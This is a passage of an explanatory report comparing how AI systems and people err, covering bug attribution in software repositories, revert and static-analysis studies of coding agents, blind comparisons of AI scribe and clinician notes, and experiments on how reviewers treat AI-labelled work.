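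For those repairs, researchers use the SZZ method, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. They look for commits that fix a bug, often by searching commit messages for words such as "fix". They then take the lines that each fix deleted or replaced, and use Git to find the earlier commits that last changed those lines, which they suspect of introducing the bug. If a fix replaces a line that divides by the wrong total, SZZ traces the bug to whoever last edited that line.

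*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes two weaknesses of SZZ. SZZ can identify the wrong commit when a fix deletes lines unrelated to the bug, and it has no deleted lines to trace when a fix only adds code. For example, when a programmer forgets to check for empty input, the fix just adds the missing check. If AI and people differ in how often they forget such checks, SZZ will capture different shares of their bugs.

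### Errors that never reach a commit

Mistakes that a programmer fixes before committing leave no trace in the project's history. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, recovered such mistakes from transcripts of Anthropic's Claude writing a 21,000-line Python tool, including all the tests, over several weeks in response to 678 instructions from a user. Leith searched the transcripts for a failed test followed by an edit and then a pass. Claude sometimes produced the same pattern by breaking code on purpose to confirm that a test would fail, so an AI model read each episode to separate these deliberate breaks from errors. A person then checked every episode that the model had classed as an error.

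Leith had full transcripts for 105 occasions on which Claude generated code. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests caught an error before the commit. Eight of the errors were in the tests, three were tests that Claude had failed to update after a correct change, and four (3.8% of the 105) were in the code under test. With so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 9% to 22% for all errors and 1.5% to 9% for errors in the code under test. The results also come from a single project, and some transcripts were lost because the software deletes them after 30 days by default. Claude's true error rate was probably higher than 14.3%, since that figure excludes mistakes that its own tests missed.

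Leith knows of no comparable figure for human programmers. Standard counts of software defects rely on bug trackers, formal testing and release histories, which cover code only after the commit. A programmer who mistypes a condition, sees a test fail and fixes it two minutes later has no reason to write that down. To count such mistakes, a researcher would have to record programmers' edits and test runs as they worked. Without a human figure to compare it with, the 14.3% doesn't show whether Claude makes these mistakes more or less often than people do.

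The commit history alone would have made the same project look better. Of its commits other than housekeeping, such as notes and renaming, 10% to 14% responded to a fault, while the median share of corrective commits across 7,557 GitHub projects was 20%. But the tool was only weeks old, so users had had little time to find bugs.

Leith also fact-checked what Claude told the user and found at least one factual error in 22% to 23% of responses, not counting proposed fixes. Programmers' explanations to colleagues seldom leave a transcript to check.

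### Reverts and bug fixes in open-source projects

Even when AI and human changes are in the same history, researchers have to tell them apart. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of trace that AI agents leave. Some agents commit from their own account, while others add a line to the commit message or a suffix to the developer's name. Some leave only a settings file, which suggests that the project uses the agent but doesn't show which changes it made.

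No single kind of trace was enough to identify Claude Code's commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 of them in a snapshot from October 2025, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from Claude's own account. Anyone who searched only for that account would have counted the rest as human. To test their method, the researchers labelled 495 detections by hand. Account matches were always correct. Message matches were correct in 75% of the October 2025 sample and 90.5% of the April 2026 sample. Some matches on authors' names were wrong because the authors were people called Claude.

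The researchers then compared three agents with human developers in the same projects. Aider, like OpenHands, is an open-source agent.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Difference | Bug-introduction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 32% lower | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 34% higher | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 82% lower | 0.56 |

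Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands may have more reverts because developers often use it in new projects, where they experiment more. Commit size may matter too. In a small sample, the median OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the median human commit 28. Dividing reverts by lines added instead of commits would put OpenHands' rate roughly 28% below the human one.

The bug-introduction ratio comes from a coarse version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, the researchers looked at the previous commit to the same file, without tracing individual lines. They calculated the share of these previous commits that came from the agent and divided it by the agent's share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, a ratio of 0.33 means it made about 10% of the commits just before a human bug fix. All three ratios are below one, which is evidence against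 the idea that AI commits introduce more bugs than human ones.

The evidence is weak, though. The researchers checked their method against line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed on whether the author was human or AI in 99% of them. But line-by-line SZZ attributed only about four of the cases (1.1%) to AI. A method that always answered "human" would have agreed with it 98.9% of the time, so the check is little evidence of how well the coarse version finds bugs introduced by AI. The index also lacked 15% to 46% of recent commits, so it often showed the wrong previous commit for a file. Khosravani and Mockus treat these ratios as their weakest evidence on code quality.

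Counting only human fixes may also favour the agents, because a developer who finds a bug in Claude's code may well ask Claude to repair it, and the ratio leaves such repairs out. Agents do a lot of repair work. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages contained bug-fix words, compared with 41.8% of human ones.

Counting bug fixes could mislead in the opposite direction. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after developers adopted Claude Code. Someone who used bug fixes as a measure of bugs would conclude that the AI had made the code worse, when developers may only have been fixing more old bugs.

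### The same tools on human and AI code

Static analysers search code for suspect patterns without running it, so they can find faults that no user has noticed. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions (the small units that make up a program) from open-source projects. They gave AI models the description and opening line of each function, asked them to write the rest, and ran the same analysers on both versions. The table shows the share of functions flagged at least once.

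| Language and type of finding | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defects | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| C, defects | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

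Neither people nor AI had consistently fewer defects. On security, every model did worse than people in Python and Java. In C, human code had the most high-severity findings (13,565, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models), mainly because of memory-handling errors. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Adding C showed that that conclusion depends on the language.

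Running the same tool on human and AI code makes the search equal, but the counts can still mislead. Nearly half of the defect findings in human Python code came from one rule, which flags the use of parts of a program that a naming convention marks as internal, something developers often do on purpose. The AI functions were also about half as long as the human ones, so there was less code in which to find faults. Figures from the two studies allow a rough comparison, with and without that rule, between human code and code from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model tested in Python.

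| Defect findings in Python | Human | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 functions, all rules | 150 | 65 |
| Per 100 functions, without the rule | 80 | 62 |
| Per 1,000 lines, all rules | 118 | 95 |
| Per 1,000 lines, without the rule | 62 | 92 |

GPT-3.5 looks better in every row except the last, where it looks about 50% worse. A count per function is fairer if the shorter version does the same job. But Improta and colleagues did not test whether any of the code worked, and they suspect that the models left out error handling and other checks. An analyser also cannot find defects where there is no code, and DeepSeek-Coder returned none for 19,612 of the Python functions.

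These models are also old. The GPT-3.5 code dates from 2023, and the other models, including gpt-oss-20B, which represented OpenAI in C, are fairly small. Improta and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Its functions were on average 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, depending on the language, and the analysers found 933 defects in them, against 947 in the human versions. But 30.2% of its functions had a security finding, compared with 22.7% of the human ones, and the gap was widest in Python (28.0% and 15.5%). The researchers had chosen tasks on which at least two of the older models produced the same kinds of fault, so the tasks may bring out typical AI mistakes more than typical human ones, and the results do not show how either performs on average.

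### Missing labels and conspicuous ones

Improta and colleagues knew which code was AI-written because they had generated it. In real projects, code written with undisclosed AI help can be counted as human. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran analysers on code before and after 302,579 labelled AI commits and found that 9.1% introduced at least one issue. They gave no matching figure for human commits, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace and an unreliable baseline could bias the comparison.

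The census shows how large the unlabelled share could be. GitHub Copilot's settings file appeared in 92,276 projects in December 2024, but the tool left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Labels can also disappear when maintainers accept a *pull request*, a proposed change they can review first. They often squash its commits into one, which can erase the agent's name. Another dataset lists 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to Codex in their October 2025 snapshot.

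Hidden AI work could push the measured human revert rate in either direction. Suppose a quarter of the "human" commits in the Claude Code comparison were written by AI. If developers reverted 1.1% of these, the same share as for labelled AI commits, the rate for truly human commits would be about 1.8% instead of 1.6%, and Claude Code's advantage would be larger than reported. If they reverted 3% of the hidden AI commits, the true human rate would be about 1.1% and the advantage would disappear.

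A label may also change how people treat the code. Reviewers who read labelled AI code more closely will catch more faults before the code enters the project, which will reduce reverts. If developers also watch that code more closely afterwards, surveillance bias will raise the AI's recorded error rate. The census did not measure how closely anyone reviewed the code, so it cannot separate these effects from the quality of the original work.

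Developers may also give agents easier tasks, or different ones. The agent Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly. Among changes whose titles stated their type, new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. A study of only its pull requests would therefore describe Devin's work differently from a study of only its direct commits.

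### Before the commit, at review and in production

The rate of errors before the commit has been measured only for AI, and only in one project. The evidence on review also covers only AI. Liu and colleagues cite research in which maintainers accepted most of Claude Code's pull requests, many of them after human revisions. To compare agents with people at this stage, researchers would need to know how often reviewers correct human pull requests for similar tasks.

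For code already in a project, revert rates suggest that labelled commits by Claude Code and Aider are at least as stable as human ones, although differences in tasks and review could explain the result. The analyser results are better evidence of a specific weakness, since AI-written Python had more security findings than human-written Python, both for the older models and for Opus 4.8. But an analyser finding is not a failure, and many of these weaknesses may never cause harm.

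None of these studies measures failures in production. Liu and colleagues come closest. They tracked 464,900 issues from the commit that introduced each one to the project's latest version, where 22.7% remained. Most were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Some were more serious, such as a reference to an undefined variable that Devin added to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl. It would cause an error whenever that part of the program ran, and a maintainer removed it 42 days later. Without a human baseline, neither the survival rate nor such cases show whether AI code fails more often than human code.

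Incidents such as the Amazon outages that news reports have linked to AI coding tools don't show how often AI-written code fails either. A company could calculate a failure rate if it traced every production failure to the change that caused it, recorded whether AI had written that change, and counted all the AI-written and human-written changes it had released.

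## What do blind comparisons of AI and human clinical notes show?

Blind comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether AI systems or clinicians write better clinical notes. In the comparison that covered the most AI tools, raters who did not know who had written each note scored the clinicians' notes higher in all five cases. In a smaller Australian test, the AI notes scored higher. The results conflict partly because the comparisons differed in their recordings, in how the clinicians worked and in what raters counted as a fault.

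### Why notes suit a fair comparison

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a structured note. The clinician is then supposed to check the draft, correct it and sign it.

Comparing AI and human clinical notes avoids several problems that affect comparisons of driving and software. A person and an AI can write up the same consultation, so neither gets the easier cases. Assessors can check both notes against a recording of the consultation instead of treating the human note as correct. They can also do this without knowing who wrote which note, as long as the style doesn't reveal the author.

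Ordinary practice has no such check, because the clinician's note is usually the only record of the conversation. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings of 49 visits to clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised, and only 21 accurately reflected those the clinician had raised. For nearly every type of issue, most notes left something out. People don't file incident reports about omissions like these, so probably almost none are recorded as errors.

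### The Veterans Health Administration study

For the Veterans Health Administration, Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran the blind comparison that included the most AI tools. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty blinded raters scored the notes, with six raters per note, according to NEJM Clinician.

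The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). They scored each note from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination (invented content), for a total between 10 and 50.

| Case | Recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
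| Heart failure, seen by a nurse | Clear | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The last two gaps were not statistically significant, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026). Human notes also scored higher on all ten qualities. The largest differences were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026).

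The noisy back pain case accounts for more than half of the overall difference between human and AI notes. Across all five cases, human notes averaged 41.2 points and AI notes 32.6, a gap of 8.6. Without the back pain case, the averages are 40.5 and 35.7, a gap of just under five. Clinicians scored highest on the back pain case, so the recording contained enough for a good note. How much the AI's weaker performance in noise matters in practice depends on how often consultations are that noisy.

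The study has other limits. Contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual products, so the averages may hide some good ones. The clinicians wrote without the constraints of a real clinic. Nobody edited the AI drafts, although clinicians are supposed to edit them before signing. Taylor Anderson, a physician who led an earlier test of five AI scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited note that would go into the chart.

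The sponsor, the VA, had no obvious reason to want a poor result for AI, since it is extending AI scribes to all its facilities in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

### Studies with better results for AI

*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI scribes on four simulated consultations in Australian general practice. Two general practitioners (GPs) each saw two actors playing patients and typed their own notes. Three other GPs watched videos of the consultations and scored all 20 notes on a 50-point scale, without knowing that GPs had written some of them. Each AI scribe's notes averaged between 40 and 45 points, and the GPs' notes averaged 38.

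The overall differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.071), and about three quarters of the gap between the GPs and the AI scribes came from one rater, who gave the human notes 27 points on average and the AI notes 39.5. The other two raters scored the AI notes only 1.8 and 2.5 points higher. The GPs still had the lowest scores for both accuracy and thoroughness, the two qualities on which the raters agreed most. But four human notes from two doctors are too few to show how GPs in general compare with AI.

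The GPs also had the second-lowest score for freedom from hallucination. The raters counted anything they could not verify from the consultation as hallucinated, including a doctor's unspoken reasoning. For example, one GP said "let's get some blood tests done" and wrote down a liver function test. Another note recorded a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit, which nobody had mentioned aloud. If the doctors intended these things, the raters recorded errors that the doctors had not made. The raters also agreed poorly with each other about hallucination, so these scores deserve little weight.

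In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues compared AI and physician notes from 97 real visits in five specialties. They all had ties to Suki, the company whose AI scribe they tested. For each specialty, one physician who had not seen the patients wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts. Two blinded reviewers then compared each physician's note with the AI's and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes (p = 0.01).

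Physicians' notes also scored slightly higher overall, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.20 for the AI's. They were more accurate, concise and consistent, while the AI's were more thorough and better organised. Yet reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. Reviewers can evidently prefer a note with more invented content if it is also fuller and easier to follow.

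The most favourable result for AI comes from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared unedited AI notes with the handwritten notes clinicians made during 49 real encounters. Assessors applied the same list of error types and severity grades to both. The AI note was better in 48 encounters and tied in one. Moderate-to-severe hallucinations, distortions and omissions were each at least five times as frequent in the handwritten notes. Blinding is difficult in such a comparison because assessors can tell that a person wrote the handwritten note unless someone types it up first.

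### Why the results differ

Another small comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, scored 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, though the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy. The table includes this comparison alongside the other four.

| Study | Consultations | How people wrote their notes | Higher overall score |
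|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 simulated, some with difficult audio | From a recording | Human, by 8.6 points out of 50 |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 real, without recordings too poor to transcribe | From a recording and transcript | Human, by 0.05 points out of 5 |
| Foo and colleagues | 4 simulated | On their own consultations | AI, by about 5 points out of 50 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | 18 real | In their usual practice | AI, by 2.5 points out of 40 |
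| *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* | 49 real | By hand during the encounter | AI, by 2.0 points out of 5 |

Checking AI and human notes equally exposed faults in the human notes that hospitals would not normally count, but it did not always show that the AI was better. In the driving data, aligning the records turned Waymo's apparent disadvantage into an advantage. In the veterans study, the AI still did much worse than clinicians when both were judged by the same standard.

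Human notes scored higher than AI notes when people wrote from a recording of someone else's consultation, with no patient to attend to, and lower when clinicians documented their own consultations. The five studies also differ in tools, patients and raters, so they can't establish the cause, but a clinician who has to talk, examine and type may well forget things that someone working from a recording would include. The studies of clinicians' own notes are more relevant to a clinic deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe, because it needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with those its clinicians write now.

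The results also depend on who writes the human notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of AI with professional human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. The veterans study did not include professional scribes, whose notes might have widened the human lead.

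Audio quality probably explains some of the remaining conflict. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings with very poor sound, whereas Reddy and colleagues deliberately included background noise and masks. A test with only clear recordings would miss errors that an AI scribe makes in a noisy clinic, and one with many difficult recordings would exaggerate them.

Using the recording as the reference standard can also favour the AI. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes can document only what people say aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, the AI note will leave it out, and a rater with only the audio can't mark that as an omission. If the doctor's own note includes the swelling, the same rater may count it as a hallucination. This problem mainly affects comparisons with clinicians who were in the room.

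The PDQI-9 is also a poor measure of error. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, by Suki, the company behind the 31% and 20% figures, criticises the scale because a wrong dose can have little effect on the total score of an otherwise well-organised note. If a rater lowers the accuracy score from 5 to 3 because of a dangerous dose, the note loses two points out of 50, the same as a note that is slightly too long and slightly untidy.

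Suki also found that raters of 84 pairs of AI notes could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, whereas Palm and colleagues had reported high agreement on that question. The two findings come from different notes, so one does not refute the other, but the conflict makes the exact size of the gap between 31% and 20% uncertain.

Similar total scores can hide differences that matter to clinicians. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a larger test, in which eight blinded clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, so total scores did not differ. Yet 95.5% of the physicians' summaries were trusted by both of their reviewers, compared with 85.3% of the AI's.

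### One set of notes, several error rates

Counting individual errors keeps a wrong dose separate from an untidy layout, but the count depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer judges. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial AI scribes. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its products in the audit.

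The team ran 142 consultations through the scribes and obtained 565 notes. It wrote 40 of the consultations itself and took the rest, which were recorded or simulated visits, from existing British and American collections. An AI model searched every note twelve times, flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these against the full transcript. The team instructed them to reject a possible error if they could reasonably defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements.

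The reviewers upheld 618 findings, which affected 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some findings were serious. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment for a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

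The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding the findings about invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues then had one of the reviewing models rejudge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction. It now had to uphold any proposed error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

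| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of upheld errors by 8.5 on the same notes. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. The lenient review upheld every error that the full strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more.

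Neither result is the true error rate. The lenient instruction lowers the threshold for what counts as an error and may let in more false reports, while the strict one probably excludes real errors. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed samples of the findings without knowing the panel's decisions. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld findings but also judged all 13 rejected ones to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. However, the rejected findings were drawn from those the panel had rated as highly important, and the clinicians accepted all but one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

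### Why an AI-only rate needs a human rate from the same review

The audit included no human notes, so it can't show whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians. Palm and colleagues reported error rates of 31% for AI notes and 20% for physicians' notes, a ratio of about one and a half. The audit's 31.3% almost matches their AI figure, but borrowing their physician figure wouldn't let the audit confirm that ratio.

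The match is a coincidence, because the two studies counted errors differently. Palm and colleagues asked reviewers whether a note contained any hallucination. Fox and colleagues also counted omissions, misplaced text and other faults, but only those that survived a hostile review. With the lenient instruction, AI notes would look almost five times as bad as the physicians' notes in the same comparison.

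Using a different error rate from another study could even reverse the ranking. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study of its own scribe in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians who reviewed the same notes unaided found them in 6.2%. Compared with the 20% figure for physicians, the AI's error rate would look slightly higher using the first result and about a third as high using the second.

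The AI and human notes also have to come from similar consultations. In the audit, the share of AI notes with an upheld error ranged from 13.5% in one group of consultations written by the team to 43.4% in the recorded British ones. Comparing an AI error rate with a human rate from easier or harder consultations could therefore mislead, even if both studies used the same reviewers and instructions.

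Reviewing AI and human notes by the same process removes most of these problems, but the process may still catch a larger share of one side's errors than the other's. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of proposed omissions. At those rates, 100 proposed fabrications would produce about 25 recorded errors, and 100 proposed omissions about six. Some of the rejected omissions were trivial, so not every rejection missed a real error. But if clinicians mostly omit things and an AI scribe more often invents them, a strict review would make the AI look worse than a lenient one would.

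A lenient review has the opposite weakness, because it can make good and bad writers look alike. Under the strict instruction, the share of proposed errors that the reviewers upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst of the three scribes as for the best. Under the lenient one, the ratio was 1.2, and two of the scribes changed places. A comparison with clinicians would be more convincing if the ranking stayed the same under both instructions. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since the AI models' work on all 565 notes cost about $530.

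## Do people treat an error differently when they think an AI made it?

People do not consistently search harder for errors in work they believe an AI produced. Two experiments published in 2026 put different labels on identical work, and on average an AI label made no clear difference to the errors reviewers caught. Reviewers do miss many errors when an AI suggests the wrong answer. People may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are, though they seem to react similarly to other people's blatant mistakes.

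Believing that an AI did the work can change how hard a reviewer searches for errors, which changes the capture rate. It can also change how heavily people weigh an error once it is found, which affects decisions even if the records are equal. Suppose an AI and an employee each make 100 errors a year and a reviewer finds 50 of each one's errors. The record is fair, but a manager who tolerates 40 errors from software and 80 from a person will withdraw only the AI, and better recording would not change that.

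### Errors found under different labels

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when firms call an AI agent an "employee" and give it a job title and a place on the organisation chart. They gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but some managers read that they had drafted them with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The analysis covers 813 managers, 713 of whom returned documents.

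The table shows the share of errors that managers caught. For each of the two employee labels, the figure is the AI tool group's average plus the label's estimated effect.

| Managers | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Employer has no AI agents on its organisation chart | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Employer has AI agents on its organisation chart | 37% | 30% | 42% |

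Overall, managers missed about 59% of the errors, whatever the label. Only managers whose employers already listed AI agents on a chart caught fewer errors when the work was attributed to an AI employee rather than an AI tool. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged items that were real errors, fell by 16%. If an AI employee and a person at such a firm made the same number of errors, the AI's recorded error rate would be about 29% lower than the person's, based on the capture rates in the last row.

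That last figure is uncertain. Among the 1,261 managers in the initial survey, 23% worked at firms with AI agents on a chart. If the share was the same among the 713 who returned documents, each label in the bottom row had only about 55 managers. The higher figure for the human label may also be due to chance. The labels were assigned at random, so differences between firms cannot explain the gap within that row, but they might explain why the gap appears only there. Wiles and colleagues checked whether the managers' own AI use, industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did.

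The managers who caught fewer errors also asked for a second review more often. In the same subgroup, when an unnecessary request would cost them money, the share who asked rose from 50% for the AI tool to about 72% for the AI employee. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles says "they're just kind of kicking it down the road". A careful second reviewer might still catch some of the missed errors, so the firm's overall capture rate could fall by less than the managers' did.

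A summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports an 18% drop in errors identified, from a study of more than 1,200 managers. The summary omits that the research found no average effect across all managers, so a reader could easily apply the 18% to firms where the label made little difference.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) also measured whether reviewers caught mistakes. Its 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed code revision, which carried either a human or an AI label and was either correct or incorrect. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often they accepted incorrect revisions or rejected correct ones.

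*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Microsoft in which 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a note stating whether its author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label did not change how the engineers rated the code or its author, or how many comments they made. However, they rated identical code higher when they thought a senior colleague had written it.

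The Microsoft result is weaker evidence about capture, because the researchers counted reviewers' comments instead of the planted bugs they found. The study also did not check whether each engineer noticed the AI label, so some may have overlooked it. Some clearly did notice, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the label and 7 of 236 without it.

### Longer looks and stricter intentions

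Reviewers may spend more time on AI-labelled work without reading it more closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others.

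Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which suggests they read in no more detail. An earlier study that the researchers cite linked longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the extra time might raise the capture rate. The researchers can't tell whether it did, because they planted faults but did not measure how many participants found.

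In a survey of developers for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 51% said they reviewed AI-written changes with complicated logic more strictly than human-written ones. About 53% said they would rely on a human author's reasoning, while 15% would trust AI output because it passed its tests. But respondents reported using about three kinds of check whether a human or an AI wrote the code. For AI code, they ran or inspected tests more often and asked for clarification less often.

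These answers describe intentions. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants also said that they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data did not support this. Questionnaire wording can also encourage such answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on other survey questions about AI-written code, acknowledges that phrases such as "low-effort AI-generated contributions" may have influenced respondents.

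An AI label can also make people suspicious without helping them find errors. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed an article to a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw it with an AI label. Those who saw the label considered the article less accurate than those who didn't. If reviewers turn such general distrust into specific complaints, they will add false reports to the AI's record without increasing the share of its real errors that get recorded.

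### Errors missed because a machine suggested the answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

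The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

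A hospital that measured the AI's errors by counting radiologists' corrections would therefore miss a large share of them, since a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion corrects nothing. The exact shares may not apply to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which may be far more than a hospital would tolerate.

The experiment also had no group that received the same wrong suggestions from a supposed human colleague. The results show that radiologists follow wrong suggestions they attribute to AI, but they might follow a respected colleague just as readily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals with the same limit. Wrong AI advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without advice.

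In a real clinical setting, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found evidence that physicians did not copy an AI chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could hardly tell clinical notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot had erred, so it doesn't show how often physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

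### How heavily people weigh an error they have seen

Research on how people weigh errors owes much to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 participants played admissions officers predicting how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone who made or saw predictions also learned the true results. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

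The model was more accurate than the participants. Yet people who had seen it perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than they did. Four more studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants, found the same tendency. One replaced the participant's own predictions with another person's, so overconfidence in oneself cannot be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

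*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In its six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both results can be correct, because the aversion in the 2015 studies appeared after participants had seen the algorithm make errors.

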